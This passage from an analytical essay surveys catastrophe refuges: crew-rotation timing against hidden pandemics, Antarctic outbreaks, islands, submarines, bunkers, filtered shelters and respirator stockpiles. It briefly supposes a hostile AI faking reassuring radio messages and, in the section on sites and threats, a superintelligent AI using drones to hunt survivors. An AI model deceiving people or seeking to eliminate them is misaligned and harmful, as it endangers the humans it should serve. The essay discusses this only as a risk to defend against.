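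Lowering the minimum would be valuable. In Hanson's example, based on how deaths in wars are distributed, the yearly chance of an event that leaves fewer than 100 people alive is one in 500,000, and the chance of one that leaves nobody is less than one in three million. If stored sperm or embryos made it possible to restart from one woman, the yearly risk of extinction would fall to about a sixth. These figures don't support Hanson's claim elsewhere in the chapter that reducing the minimum a hundredfold would be worth a factor of fifty. They also depend on extrapolating from past wars to events far larger than any on record.

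Hanson and Jebari disagree about what survivors would need. Jebari wants solar panels, machines for making tools and a database of human knowledge. Hanson thinks most of this would soon be useless, because 100 people can't maintain an industrial society and their machines would break. He would put hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers in the refuge and have them periodically return to a protected region to keep their skills fresh, though few hunter-gatherers seem likely to agree to live in a mine. Hanson is probably right about the machines if nobody outside survives, but Jebari's supplies would be much more useful if a few million people do.

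Jebari would choose most of the occupants by lottery, as American courts choose jurors, and pay them a little for lost income. They would be aged 18 to 40, with roughly equal numbers of men and women, and could bring their families. A small permanent staff would include engineers, doctors, psychologists and gardeners. He worries about boredom and quarrels, which also troubled the eight people sealed inside Biosphere 2, an artificial habitat in Arizona, in the early 1990s. To counter them, he suggests gardens, exercise, plenty of space and useful work. Few people would agree to spend their whole lives there, so he proposes replacing the occupants about once a year.

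### When a new crew may carry the danger in

When a refuge changes crews, the new crew may bring in a disease that is already spreading unnoticed. Having several refuges helps if their crews change at different times.

Suppose that each crew stays for 180 days and that the hidden phase lasts 100 days. Suppose also that crews change at even intervals, that everyone in a refuge changes at once, and that people recognise the danger on a random day. A crew is certainly safe if it went in at least 100 days before that day, because the disease had not yet begun to spread.

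| Number of refuges | Time between crew changes | How long the longest-serving crew has been inside | Chance that at least one crew went in before the spread began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 days | 0 to 180 days | 44% |
| 2 | 90 days | 90 to 180 days | 89% |
| 3 | 60 days | 120 to 180 days | 100% |

With one refuge, the crew is safe only if the danger is discovered during the last 80 days of its 180-day stay, or 44 percent of the time. With two, the longest-serving crew has always been inside for at least 90 days, so it falls short of the required 100 only during the first 10 days after each change. With three, the longest-serving crew has always been inside for at least 120 days, which is enough.

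In general, if T is the length of stay, k the number of refuges and H the hidden phase, at least one crew is always safe when

T(1 − 1/k) ≥ H

The stay must therefore be longer than the hidden phase, however many refuges there are. With Jebari's yearly changes, two refuges would be enough for a hidden phase of up to six months. No practical schedule could cope with a hidden phase as long as HIV's.

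Meeting the condition in full also protects against an attacker who knows the timetable. With one refuge, the attacker could release the disease shortly before a crew change, and the 44 percent figure would no longer apply. The timetable would be hard to keep secret, and so would the location, which Jebari wants to be a state secret. Three refuges of 150 people, each changing crews every 180 days, would produce about 900 former occupants a year, and someone would probably talk.

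Only one of the three crews is certain to be safe, so each refuge has to hold enough people to rebuild on its own. Three groups of 50 would not be equivalent to one group of 150. We would need five refuges to be sure of two safe crews in this example, which would also provide a spare if one refuge flooded or its reactor failed.

Quarantine can replace part of the stay. If the new crew spends Q days cut off from everyone else before going in, the condition becomes

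Q + T(1 − 1/k) ≥ H

Ten days of quarantine would raise the figure for two refuges from 89 to 100 percent. Jebari recommends at least a few weeks. A single refuge could be enough with a quarantine of 100 days, but the quarantine building would then need to be as well isolated as the refuge.

The condition is stricter than it needs to be for many diseases, because hardly anyone is infected early in the hidden phase. Suppose infections double every three days until everyone is infected on day 100. A crew of 150 chosen at random on day 70 would have about a one in seven chance of including an infected person. On day 40, the chance would be about one in 7,000. On these assumptions, even a single refuge would be free of infection about 87 percent of the time. The advantage shrinks if the disease remains hidden long after most people have caught it.

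### What breaks the isolation

All this assumes that nothing enters the refuge between crew changes. If a truck brings fresh food every 30 days and its driver or cargo could carry the disease, T is really 30 days and no number of refuges is enough. A visiting repair crew would cause the same problem. An air leak could let in a disease that spreads outdoors, even if every occupant went in healthy.

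Antarctic stations had to keep covid out in 2020. Their operators quarantined and tested people before they travelled, according to *It's just that uncertainty that eats away at people*. Staff left cargo untouched for 72 hours and then disinfected it. *An exploration of the political, social, economic and cultural factors* reports that at least 1,000 people at 38 stations got through the winter without a case of covid. In December, 36 people at Chile's Bernardo O'Higgins station tested positive. The precautions worked for most of a year against a disease that everyone was looking for, but there would be no test for an unknown one.

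Infections can also persist inside a closed group. *An outbreak of common colds at an Antarctic base* (Allen, Bradburne and colleagues, 1973) describes a case among fourteen men wintering at a British base on Adelaide Island, off the Antarctic Peninsula, in 1969. The last aircraft left on 18 March, and none of the men had a cold for the next 17 weeks. Two men left with their dog teams at the end of June. On 14 July one of the remaining twelve developed a cold, which spread through the base over the next two weeks. The paper's summary lists six men with colds, while its detailed results list eight with similar symptoms and two more with attacks of sneezing.

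Allen and colleagues thought a virus was the most likely cause, because the men fell ill one after another, but they never found it. They gave nasal fluid from the patients to ten volunteers in England, and only one developed even a doubtful cold. The samples had spent ten weeks in a refrigerator on a ship, so any virus in them may have died on the way. Before the outbreak, the virus could have survived in one of the men until something set it off, perhaps a sudden drop in temperature four days before the first illness. It could also have survived on something in the base. At midwinter the men had opened new boxes and put on suits with used handkerchiefs in the pockets, but nobody fell ill for another three weeks, so the handkerchiefs were an unlikely source.

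Better evidence came from the South Pole in 1978, where researchers found parainfluenza viruses, which cause coughs and colds, in the throats of sick and healthy people throughout eight and a half months of isolation (*Persistent parainfluenza virus shedding during isolation at the South Pole*, 1981). Illness broke out after 10 weeks and again after 29. In an earlier experiment, Holmes, Allen and colleagues gave a virus to some of 13 isolated men (*Studies of respiratory viruses in personnel at an Antarctic base*, 1971). It apparently spread to the others, reinfected people and persisted in the group.

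The colds on Adelaide Island appeared after 118 days, longer than the whole hidden phase in the illustration, and the second South Pole outbreak came after about 203 days, longer than a crew's entire stay. These cases undermine quarantine and the more generous 87 percent, because a crew with one infected member might seem healthy for months. The basic condition still holds, since a crew that went in before a new disease existed can't be carrying it. Occupants should therefore rely on their entry date rather than on how well they feel.

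### Knowing when to come out

A refuge for catastrophes without warning should keep its door closed by default. Its occupants then only have to keep the door closed after a catastrophe begins, rather than notice the catastrophe in time to close it.

Jebari fears that the people inside might open the door too early, especially if they have relatives outside. He suggests a temporary lock that closes automatically after a signal of a global catastrophe, such as a steep fall in the world's stock markets. But markets close at weekends, and an attack that killed most people within hours might be over before trading resumed. A false alarm would be less serious than a missed attack, since it would only keep people inside for a while. Alternatively, he suggests requiring a majority vote to open the door. He admits that nobody knows how people would behave, and hopes to learn from the first crews.

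Radiation is the easiest danger to judge, because the occupants can measure it. By a common rule of thumb, radiation from ordinary nuclear fallout drops to a tenth with every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. After two weeks it is about a thousandth of its level after one hour. Cobalt fallout would take about 53 years to drop that much, which is one reason Jebari wants provisions for at least a few decades.

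Disease is much harder to rule out. Silence on the radio could mean that everyone is dead, or that the power is off. A reassuring message could be wrong, and a hostile AI might fake one. The crew could send out volunteers and then keep them away from the others long enough for any illness to appear. In the illustration, that would take at least 100 days, and the Antarctic cases are a reason to wait longer. Even then, five healthy volunteers wouldn't prove much, because if going outside killed 45 percent of people, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that all five survived.

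A refuge can wait too long to open, because food runs out and people outside may need help. Hanson points out that a refuge with too few people to restart the species alone would have to open at the right moment to save enough of those outside. The danger could still kill the occupants if they opened too early, but after too long a wait there might be nobody left to join. A refuge with 150 people and decades of food could wait for clearer evidence from its instruments and volunteers.

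## Islands, submarines and sealed shelters

Islands, submarines and existing bunkers each offer part of the protection of a refuge where 150 people live behind a closed door with decades of food. Nobody has yet built such a refuge.

### Remote islands

The world has perhaps a million islands. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green looked for the few that could keep people alive after a catastrophe. Their ideal island is several thousand kilometres from any large settlement, away from shipping routes and preferably without an airport. It has between 100 and 1,000 inhabitants, fertile land, its own energy, a harbour, and a mountain at least a kilometre high in case of tsunamis. It has no active volcano, and the law allows people to build there.

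They compare 15 places, from Japan to North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, whose inhabitants try to kill anyone who approaches. One of their favourites is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean. It is 3,000 km from the nearest permanent settlement, and the return trip by ship takes 28 days. It has fresh water, deep fjords for harbours and about 3,000 sheep. The winds that circle Antarctica might also delay fallout from the north.

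But only about 45 people live there, at a scientific station, which is less than half of Turchin and Green's minimum. The islands have no large trees, so survivors without stored materials couldn't build ships and might never leave. A supply ship normally visits about four times a year, and any visit could bring in an infection.

Birds could carry influenza to an island, and mirror bacteria could arrive on the wind. Ships with infected people on board might spend months after a catastrophe looking for somewhere to land. Turchin and Green therefore suggest adding a bunker to the island, or using it as a harbour for a submarine. Distance alone protects much better against short-range drones, which couldn't cross the sea unless somebody brought them.

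### Countries that could close their borders

A country of several million people could do far more to rebuild than 45 scientists could. *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) ranked 20 island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders, comparing their location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland.

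A later ranking, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, combined 14 indices into a score from 0 to 1. The same three countries led, with 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58. According to Newswise, the criteria included education, military strength, health security and vulnerability to climate change, and Japan and Cuba ranked fourth and fifth.

These scores mostly describe how well a country could hold out after closing its borders. Boyd and Wilson acknowledge that the 2020 ranking leaves out how quickly a country could close them. Australia received more than nine million visitors in 2019 and Iceland about two million, so a disease that spread unnoticed would probably reach both within weeks. Boyd and Wilson also wonder whether a large island within a country, such as Tasmania or New Zealand's South Island, would make a better refuge than the whole country.

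One study of nuclear winter first estimated how much food 38 island countries could produce in the most severe case, with 150 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere. Only five could still produce 2,200 calories a day for each inhabitant.

| Country | Calories produced per person per day, normally | In a severe nuclear winter | Extra people it could feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 85 million |
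| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | 231,000 |

These figures come from a summary of the preprint, and the published paper revised some of them without changing the main conclusions. Together the five countries could feed about 120 million people, or 1.5 percent of humanity, with Australia producing nearly all of that food.

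Boyd and Wilson then compared the islands on 13 factors, including energy, manufacturing, political stability and social cohesion. Australia came first again and New Zealand second, but Boyd and Wilson became much less confident about New Zealand after examining it more closely. The milk powder it normally exports could supply about 90 percent of the calories its people need, even in a severe nuclear winter. But moving the milk from farms to factories and then to cities takes diesel, and New Zealand imports all of its refined fuel because its only refinery has closed. It also imports tyres, lubricants and many spare parts. Boyd and Wilson think that without trade, the country could slide back to eighteenth-century farming.

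The size of the harvest is also uncertain. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* cites modelling in which New Zealand's crop yields fall by between 8 and 61 percent. With 3°C of cooling, wheat in Canterbury would ripen about 40 days late, and grain in the far south might not ripen at all.

*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 152 documents on which places could best withstand pandemics, darkened skies and the loss of infrastructure. It concludes that nowhere is resilient to everything and that Australia could withstand the widest range of catastrophes. The review supports the earlier rankings less than it seems to, because Boyd co-wrote it and its results depend partly on how often other documents, including his, name each country. Australia's alliance with the United States could make it a target in a nuclear war.

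### How well isolation has worked

On 7 November 1918, during the influenza pandemic, the steamship *Talune* reached New Zealand-occupied Western Samoa with sick people on board, and officials let passengers land. About 8,500 people died, more than a fifth of the population, most of them within two months. American Samoa, less than 100 km away, had no influenza deaths. Its governor, John Poyer, had heard about the epidemic by radio and quarantined arriving ships, and Samoans guarded the beaches to turn boats away.

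Covid data support the same conclusion on a larger scale. Jehn and colleagues report 65 extra deaths per 100,000 people on islands and 194 elsewhere. Places that tried to exclude or eliminate the virus had slightly fewer deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021, while other places had about 167 extra deaths per 100,000. Many of the places that tried were islands, so it is hard to separate the effect of the policy from the effect of being an island. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not on the mainland.

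Baum and Adams (2022) argue in *Pandemic Refuges* that a refuge doesn't have to be an island. Their examples are China and Western Australia, which both kept covid rare for two years. China did so even though it has land borders with 14 countries and the pandemic began there.

| Place | Reported cases per 100,000 by 18 January 2022 | Reported deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 9 | 0.4 |
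| Western Australia | 49 | 0.3 |
| New South Wales | 8,011 | 11 |
| United States | 19,553 | 255 |

China's true number of cases was certainly higher. An independent model's estimate is about 1,360 cases per 100,000 people, still a small fraction of the model's estimate for the United States.

Baum and Adams call such places "open" refuges because they kept trading. Western Australia went on exporting iron ore throughout, which requires far fewer travellers than tourism does. The governments of China and Western Australia had little in common politically, but both could control movement, and most people supported keeping the virus out. Chinese officials once tested more than 280,000 local residents after two people brought the virus across the border from Myanmar.

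Omicron ended both refuges. It was already spreading in Western Australia when the state slightly relaxed its border rules in February 2022, and the border opened fully on 2 March. The delay had given the state time to vaccinate most people. China kept its restrictions until December, and estimates of the deaths that followed run to more than a million.

These successes are poor evidence about a catastrophe that comes without warning. Poyer had warning by radio, and Western Australia closed its border in April 2020, more than three months after the first reports from Wuhan. RAND's silent pathogen could infect half the world before anyone had a reason to close a border. Baum and Adams acknowledge that covid gives only limited support to refuges isolated in advance.

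Places that isolate themselves before an outbreak can also fail. In December 2021 covid reached Belgium's Princess Elisabeth station in Antarctica. Everybody there had been vaccinated. New arrivals had been tested in Belgium, quarantined for ten days in Cape Town, and been tested again before and after the flight south. One of them tested positive a week after reaching the station, and 16 of the 25 people there had caught it by early January. Ten days should have revealed most infections caught in Belgium, so the most likely source is Cape Town, where Omicron was spreading fast. None of the cases was severe.

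### Submarines

A submarine can cut off contact more completely than an island because it carries its own air. Turchin and Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, propose converting an American Ohio-class missile submarine, which has a crew of 155. Its reactor supplies power to make oxygen and fresh water from seawater, and the sea carries away waste heat, which would be a problem in an underground shelter. They would remove the weapons, recruit an international crew and perhaps sail under the United Nations flag. To keep others from mistaking the submarine for a warship, they would paint it yellow and have it broadcast a signal. The crew could switch the signal off if hiding became safer.

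Turchin and Green estimate how long supplies would last by replacing its 24 missiles, which weigh 59 tonnes each, with the same weight of food and equipment. If each person uses 5 kg a day, that gives

(24 × 59,000 kg) / (155 × 5 kg per day) ≈ 1,827 days

or five years. But missiles are much denser than most supplies. Each is about 13.6 metres long and 2.1 metres wide, so all 24 take up roughly 1,100 cubic metres. If packed supplies weigh half a tonne per cubic metre, that space would hold enough for only about two years. The crew could stretch this by eating mostly dry rice, since each person would need only about 600 grams a day.

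The need for repairs would then limit how long a submarine could serve as a refuge. Turchin and Green think it could last at most about five years without an overhaul in port, because seawater corrodes the hull, marine life grows on it and machinery breaks. Most submarines also use up chemicals to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Turchin and Green give three months as the longest known time under water. British missile submarines have since made patrols of more than 200 days, still far short of five years. A refuge submarine could stay in one place to reduce wear, and in many catastrophes it could surface after the first few months.

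They estimate that converting an old submarine would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. The upper figure looks more realistic, because the US Navy spent roughly $1 billion each to refit four Ohio-class submarines to carry cruise missiles. Their estimate of $2 billion for a purpose-built refuge seems too low, since they also report a price of $6 billion for the navy's next missile submarine.

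A much cheaper proposal is to prepare the crews already at sea. Turchin and Green suggest crewing submarines with equal numbers of men and women and stocking them with seeds, tools, books and instructions for rebuilding, at a cost of up to $100 million. If ten submarines are at sea on 90-day patrols and leave port at even intervals, at least one crew has always been away for 81 days or more. That is longer than the 51 days in which RAND's silent pathogen could infect half the world. Missile submarines therefore already provide some protection against a disease with a short hidden phase, although their crews are still mostly men.

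Submarine crews would eventually have to come ashore, where they might be exposed to the infection that killed everyone else, so Turchin and Green want each submarine to have a stocked island harbour. Even with one, they estimate a 1 to 10 percent chance that a submarine refuge would save humanity, depending on the catastrophe.

### What happened in Biosphere 2

People sealed in a shelter for decades would have to recycle their air and grow their food. Biosphere 2 is the best-known attempt to do both. Eight people entered the complex of glasshouses in September 1991 and stayed for two years. It covered 1.3 hectares, contained a farm, a small rainforest and an artificial ocean, and cost about $150 million.

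Oxygen in Biosphere 2 fell from 21 percent to about 14 percent in 16 months, even though the plants were supposed to keep the air breathable. That left the crew of eight with roughly as much oxygen as climbers get at 4,000 metres, and in January 1993 the managers began pumping in more. About 13 tonnes of oxygen had disappeared, around four times as much as eight people would breathe in that time.

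Jeff Severinghaus and colleagues traced the loss to soil microbes, which were using up oxygen faster than the plants could replace it. The carbon dioxide they gave off should have built up and revealed the problem, but bare concrete inside the building absorbed much of it.

The crew grew a little over 80 percent of their food and got the rest from stores. They were often hungry and lost an average of about 16 percent of their body weight. They also depended on sunlight through the roof and electricity from outside, neither of which would be reliable in a global catastrophe.

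Oxygen is easier to provide if a refuge doesn't rely on plants and soil. A group of 150 people breathes about 46 tonnes of oxygen a year. Making that much by splitting water with electricity would take around 35 kilowatts, compared with the 750 kilowatts needed to grow their food under lamps. Until someone gets a sealed ecosystem to work, stored food and machine-made oxygen are therefore the safer combination.

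Researchers have since come closer. In 2017 and 2018, two groups of four volunteers took turns living in Lunar Palace 1, a sealed habitat at Beihang University in Beijing, for a total of 370 days. The university reported that the habitat recycled about 98 percent of the materials the volunteers used. It still got its electricity from outside.

### Bunkers and biological shelters

Switzerland has shelter places for its whole population of about nine million, mostly under houses and apartment blocks. People use many of the shelters as cellars in peacetime, and the rules allow five days to get them ready. Finland's shelters have room for most of its people and must be ready within 72 hours. A missile could arrive in half an hour, so some people would have to use shelters still full of stored belongings. The thick walls would still help, but most of these shelters are meant for stays of days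 or weeks.

The American government kept a secret bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier hotel in West Virginia from the early 1960s until 1992, when *The Washington Post* exposed it. This suggests that a refuge can stay hidden for decades. But the hotel is four or five hours' drive from Washington, so members of Congress would have needed far more warning than a missile attack gives.

Private bunkers usually have the same weakness. Survival Condo, a former missile silo in Kansas, has sold half-floor apartments for about $1.5 million and advertises five years of food for around 75 people. It is strongly built, but most of its owners live elsewhere. Turchin and Green make a similar criticism of the shelters that rich people have reportedly built in New Zealand. A family that flew in during a pandemic could infect the caretakers.

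A deeper shelter is better protected from explosions but harder to cool, because rock gets about 25°C warmer with every kilometre of depth. Turchin and Green consider a self-contained bunker more than a kilometre down extremely difficult to build.

A shelter against biological threats needs clean air more than thick walls. Fans push outside air through fine filters and keep the pressure slightly higher inside than outside, so air leaks out through any cracks instead of in. Hospitals and chip factories already use this equipment. A standard high-grade filter lets through at most about 3 in 10,000 particles, and two in a row would let through about one in 11 million if they worked independently.

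If every cubic metre of outdoor air contained one mirror bacterium, a person breathing 12 cubic metres a day outdoors would inhale 12 bacteria a day. But 150 people sheltering behind two filters would together inhale one about every 17 years. In practice, many more would probably get in through opened doors, torn seals and contaminated supplies, and any that landed on damp soil could multiply without anyone inhaling them. If the power failed, the fans would stop and the occupants would have to breathe either stale air or unfiltered air.

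RAND proposes filtered "safe zones" for essential workers, but a refuge would also need permanent occupants and years of supplies. As of 2026, nobody seems to have opened a biological shelter of that kind, or any other refuge permanently crewed in case of a global catastrophe.

### The Moon

No germ, fallout cloud or ordinary drone on Earth could reach a base on the Moon. But the longest stay there so far, by Apollo 17's crew in 1972, lasted just over three days. Turchin and Green think any space refuge would probably cost more than $1 trillion, since the International Space Station cost over $100 billion and supports six people for about three months between deliveries.

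They recommend practising on Earth first. The Mars Society runs a small research station on Devon Island in the Canadian Arctic, where six people at a time live as if they were on Mars. It operates for only part of the year and grows too little food to support itself. If people can't build a self-sufficient settlement there, with air and water readily available, they have little chance of building one in space.

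### Sites and threats

None of these places is likely to be safe for long from a superintelligent AI that keeps hunting for survivors. Turchin and Green think such an AI might at first leave small groups on remote islands alone because pursuing them would take too many resources, but the drones in *AI 2027* go after people even in bunkers and submarines. For the other mechanisms, the table applies to people who are already inside when the danger appears. The biological shelter, the lunar base and the permanently occupied bunker are still hypothetical.

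| Site | Disease spread by people | Mirror bacteria | Nuclear war and famine | Armed drones | Replicators | Failure of power grids | How long it could last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small remote island | Protected until a ship lands | Exposed to wind and birds | Good if it grows its own food | Good beyond their range | Delayed by distance | Good if it can do without imports | Indefinitely, if enough people live there |
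| Large island country | Good only if it closes in time | Exposed | Australia has the most food | Poor if they are already in the country | Exposed | Difficult without imported fuel and parts | Indefinitely, perhaps with simpler technology |
| Missile submarine at sea | Good if the crew left before the spread began | Good while submerged | Good until food runs out | Good while hidden | Uncertain, and poor if they live in the sea | Good | Months now, perhaps 2 to 5 years if converted |
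| Occupied bunker | Good | Good with filters or its own air | Good unless a missile hits it | Good while the doors hold | Uncertain | Good with its own power | Years, or decades with enough stores |
| Biological shelter | Good | Good while fans and seals work | Some protection from fallout, little from blast | Depends on the walls | Poor | Good only with its own power | As long as supplies and spare filters |
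| Lunar base | Good between arrivals | Good between arrivals | Good until supplies run out | Good | Good unless a spacecraft carries them | Good until it needs parts from Earth | Months at first, longer only if self-sufficient |

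## Protecting people in their homes and workplaces

The refuges described so far would hold only a small part of humanity, even if all of them existed. Equipment in ordinary buildings could protect many more people, and most of them would already be indoors when the danger arrived.

In 2025 Patel and colleagues, the RAND researchers who described fast, silent and saturating pathogens, studied whether such equipment could work. They borrowed their method from a 1946 RAND study of what a satellite would require, written eleven years before the Soviet Union launched one, and from Herman Kahn's 1958 RAND study of how to protect civilians in a nuclear war. Patel's team assumed a near-worst case, calculated how much protection people would need, and looked for existing equipment that could provide it.

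They concentrate on about 16 million Americans whose work, such as running power stations and moving food, keeps everyone else alive. The goal is to keep at least half of them healthy, a threshold the team admits is arbitrary. Everyone else stays at home, meets nobody outside the household, and collects food from the doorstep. In the fast and silent scenarios, this has to last until 130 days after the danger is discovered, when the team assumes there will be enough vaccine for the whole country. It also assumes that everyone obeys the rules and that no essential worker stays away out of fear. Covid vaccines took most of a year, and some diseases have gone decades without one, so 130 days could easily be too short.

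### Respirators and cleaner air

A respirator is a mask that seals against the face and filters the air. Breathing in lowers the pressure inside the mask, which draws air through the filter. Large particles hit the filter's fibres because they can't turn fast enough to follow the air as it flows around the fibres. The smallest particles jitter randomly until they touch a fibre. Particles about 0.3 thousandths of a millimetre across are usually the hardest to catch, but a good filter still stops nearly all of them. Most of what reaches the wearer's lungs leaks in around the edge of the mask, so a good fit usually matters more than a better filter.

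Engineers rate a mask by its protection factor. A factor of 200 means the wearer breathes in one two-hundredth of the particles in the surrounding air. Patel and colleagues recommend reusable rubber half-masks that also filter the air the wearer breathes out. Many reusable masks release that air unfiltered through a valve, so they protect only the wearer.

Their central calculation can be written as

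dose = 10 × r / (Pᵢ × Pₒ × λ)

Here r is the number of infectious particles a sick person breathes out per hour, Pᵢ is the protection factor of the healthy worker's mask, and Pₒ is that of the sick person's mask. λ is the number of times per hour that ventilation replaces the room's air or filters clean an equivalent amount. The 10 accounts for crowding, exposure time and breathing rate in a dangerous job, such as that of an emergency worker who spends 100 hours in spaces with one infected person for every ten cubic metres.

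The team sets r at 10,000 and assumes a single particle can infect someone. With no masks and one air change an hour, the worker would inhale 100,000 infectious doses over the whole outbreak. A mask with a protection factor of 200 would reduce that to 500. If the infected people wore the same masks too, the number would fall to 2.5, and raising ventilation to 2.5 air changes an hour would bring it down to one.

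Even one dose is too many, because in the standard model of airborne infection, someone who inhales an average of one dose has a 63 percent chance of catching the disease (1 − e⁻¹). Getting the risk below 50 percent would take about 3.6 air changes an hour. Most essential workers have safer jobs than this one, so the error probably doesn't ruin the plan.

The factor of 200 matters more, and it comes from a laboratory test in which people simulated work. The team assumes that a mask without a valve would filter the wearer's exhaled breath equally well. American regulators assign half-masks a factor of only 10, because they want a figure that nearly every wearer can reach. If the masks provided only a factor of 10 in both directions, the room would need 1,000 air changes an hour, which no ordinary building could achieve.

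The equipment is cheap by the standards of national defence. Sixteen million masks at $25 each would cost $400 million, and ten million portable air filters at $50 each would cost $500 million. Each air filter could be as simple as a household fan with filters taped around it. Buying everything within a year would roughly double the price. If other countries have the same share of essential workers as the United States, the world would need about 390 million masks, costing roughly $10 billion. The team found no evidence that the United States has enough masks or air filters.

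They suggest testing the whole arrangement by using it at some isolated military bases and leaving others unprotected. If it failed to stop ordinary influenza, it would certainly fail against something worse. Stopping influenza would be much weaker evidence that it works, because influenza spreads less easily than the pathogen they have in mind.

### Finding a disease before anyone is ill

Stored masks don't help against a disease that nobody has noticed. To detect a silent pathogen, Patel and colleagues propose reading all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for particular germs. Software would look for a sequence that matches nothing known and appears day after day.

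| Sample | Amount collected each day | Genetic fragments read each day | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasal swabs | 10,000 volunteers | 515 million long ones | $129 million |
| Aircraft sewage | 10 international airports | 90 billion short ones | $131 million |

The report's summary gives 16 million and 145 billion fragments instead, but the calculation in the main text supports the figures here.

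The plan aims to detect the pathogen before one percent of Americans, or 3.4 million people, have caught it. Half the country would be infected about nine days after that point. The plan allows about a week to hand out masks and filters, which leaves about two days to decide whether to do it.

Two days is very little time. Even with Omicron, 11 days passed between the first odd test results and an official warning. Nobody could tell from an unfamiliar sequence how dangerous the infection was, and a government would have to shut most of the country over something that hadn't made anybody ill. Patel and his co-authors assume that the government would act at once, which seems to be the least believable step in their plan.

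Reading ten times as many fragments would detect the pathogen about five days earlier, when a tenth as many people had it. Doing this for both kinds of sample would cost roughly $2.6 billion a year at today's prices. That may be the best use of extra money, since it would give people more time to debate what to do.

In January 2025 Britain announced a system for rapidly sequencing samples from hospital patients with suspected severe respiratory infections. It could also detect a silent pathogen by chance, because some of those patients would be carrying it too. *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*, by a working group that the Washington research centre CSIS set up in autumn 2025, also recommends better disease surveillance.

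### How a filtered room works

If the danger is in the outdoor air, people need a room that keeps that air out. *CBR Threat Protection*, American government guidance on chemical, biological and radiological hazards, starts with the simplest method: closing the door, turning off the fans and taping over the gaps. This works for a few hours. Four people in a well-sealed bedroom of 30 cubic metres would raise the carbon dioxide level to about 3 percent in eleven hours, enough to cause headaches. Some contaminated air also leaks in and stays, so the occupants should open the windows as soon as the danger outside has passed.

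A better room has a supply of filtered air under slight pressure, like the biological shelters described earlier, so air leaks out instead of in. The flow also carries away carbon dioxide. The guidance recommends about 25 cubic metres of air an hour for each person. The room needs a second filter, made of treated carbon, to stop toxic gases, and even the best of these filters lets ammonia through.

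The share of outdoor particles that remains in the indoor air is

[S × (1 − E) + L] / (S + L + C)

S is the filtered air supply, L is the unfiltered air that leaks in, and C is the indoor air that a second filter cleans, all in air changes per hour. E is the share of particles that the supply filter catches. If S and C are both 1, E is 99.99 percent and nothing leaks in, the air inside has one particle for every 20,000 outside. If the indoor pressure drops and L rises to 0.1, the air inside has one particle for every 21 outside, and a better supply filter would barely help until someone fixed the leak.

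The same idea works in reverse for a sick person at home. If an extractor fan keeps the pressure in the sickroom lower than in the rest of the house, air flows into the room rather than out of it. NREL, an American government laboratory, tested simple ways to do this in family houses, looking for a pressure difference of at least 2.5 pascals, about a forty-thousandth of normal air pressure.

### A year behind filters

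Protecting people from mirror bacteria would take far more than a well-protected bedroom. Patel and colleagues assume that outdoor air would contain an average of 10,000 bacteria per cubic metre during the first year, reaching a million by the end of that year. Someone breathing that air all year would inhale about 88 million bacteria. If one bacterium could kill, protection would have to cut that exposure by a factor of about 100 million.

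Their best "safe zone" is a sealed building, such as a warehouse, whose air supply passes through two filters in a row. The building contains pressurised tents with their own filters, and air locks connect the parts. People eat and sleep in the tents for 12 hours a day and wear respirators to work in the outer building for eight. For ordinary homes, the team imagines kits with sealing materials, a fan that fits in a doorway, and one tent.

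In theory, the tents reduce exposure by a factor of four trillion, far more than necessary, if they have no leaks and a second filter catches as large a share as the first. Research at Los Alamos in the 1970s suggested that the second filter may catch a smaller share. The team also wants to know whether wind could force air into a large pressurised building. It considers the designs preliminary and recommends a six-month research project before anyone builds them.

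Protecting workers is harder during the other four hours of the day, which some of them have to spend outdoors. By the team's formula, their masks would need a protection factor of about 15 million. The team gives 44 million, apparently because it mistakenly used 12 hours a day instead of four. Powered hoods, the best filtering equipment it lists, reach between 10,000 and 100,000. The workers would therefore need gastight suits that carry their own air, but the team has no data on how well these perform in practice. The air usually lasts a few hours at most, and workers would bring a contaminated suit into an air lock after every trip.

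The tents' fans will stop if too few of those workers survive or agree to go outside and keep the power on. Households with solar panels and batteries could run a small fan for much longer, but they would still need food and clean water. Sealed containers would protect food packed before the bacteria arrived, and boiling should make water safe.

### Stockpiles, cleaner air and plastic tents

Most recent proposals are more modest. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk During Emergencies* (2025) argues that the American national stockpile needs reusable masks. One mask with spare filters could replace the 130 disposables a worker would use in 130 days at one a day. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* goes further, proposing that federal agencies,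 and organisations that receive federal preparedness money, keep access to at least one reusable respirator for every critical employee. Storing the masks at workplaces would avoid having to spend a week distributing them.

Masks also expire. Many disposable ones have a shelf life of five years, according to CDC's *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile*. Patel's team gives two to five years for the filters of reusable masks and five to ten for the rubber part. BlueDot Impact's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* therefore proposes that a government continually use and replace its stockpile, keeping enough to protect critical workers through a six-month pandemic. Britain plans to keep building its stockpiles of protective equipment as part of a £1 billion health protection programme, according to Hornbeck's *UK Health Security Agency to expand PPE stockpile under £1bn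 pandemic preparedness* (2026).

Unlike stockpiles, cleaner indoor air can start protecting people before anyone knows there is a danger. The US government is spending $150 million on the technology, Zimmer (2026) reported in *The New York Times*. One early prototype might eventually help protect children in day care. Having fewer ordinary colds would give people a reason to install such equipment even if they weren't worried about a catastrophe.

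Swett and Patel's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* recommends that Congress let American biodefence agencies spend more freely on things other than drugs and vaccines. *The Four Pillars* proposes combining protective equipment, cleaner buildings, early detection and rapid medical treatment, because nobody can predict which pathogen an attacker would choose.

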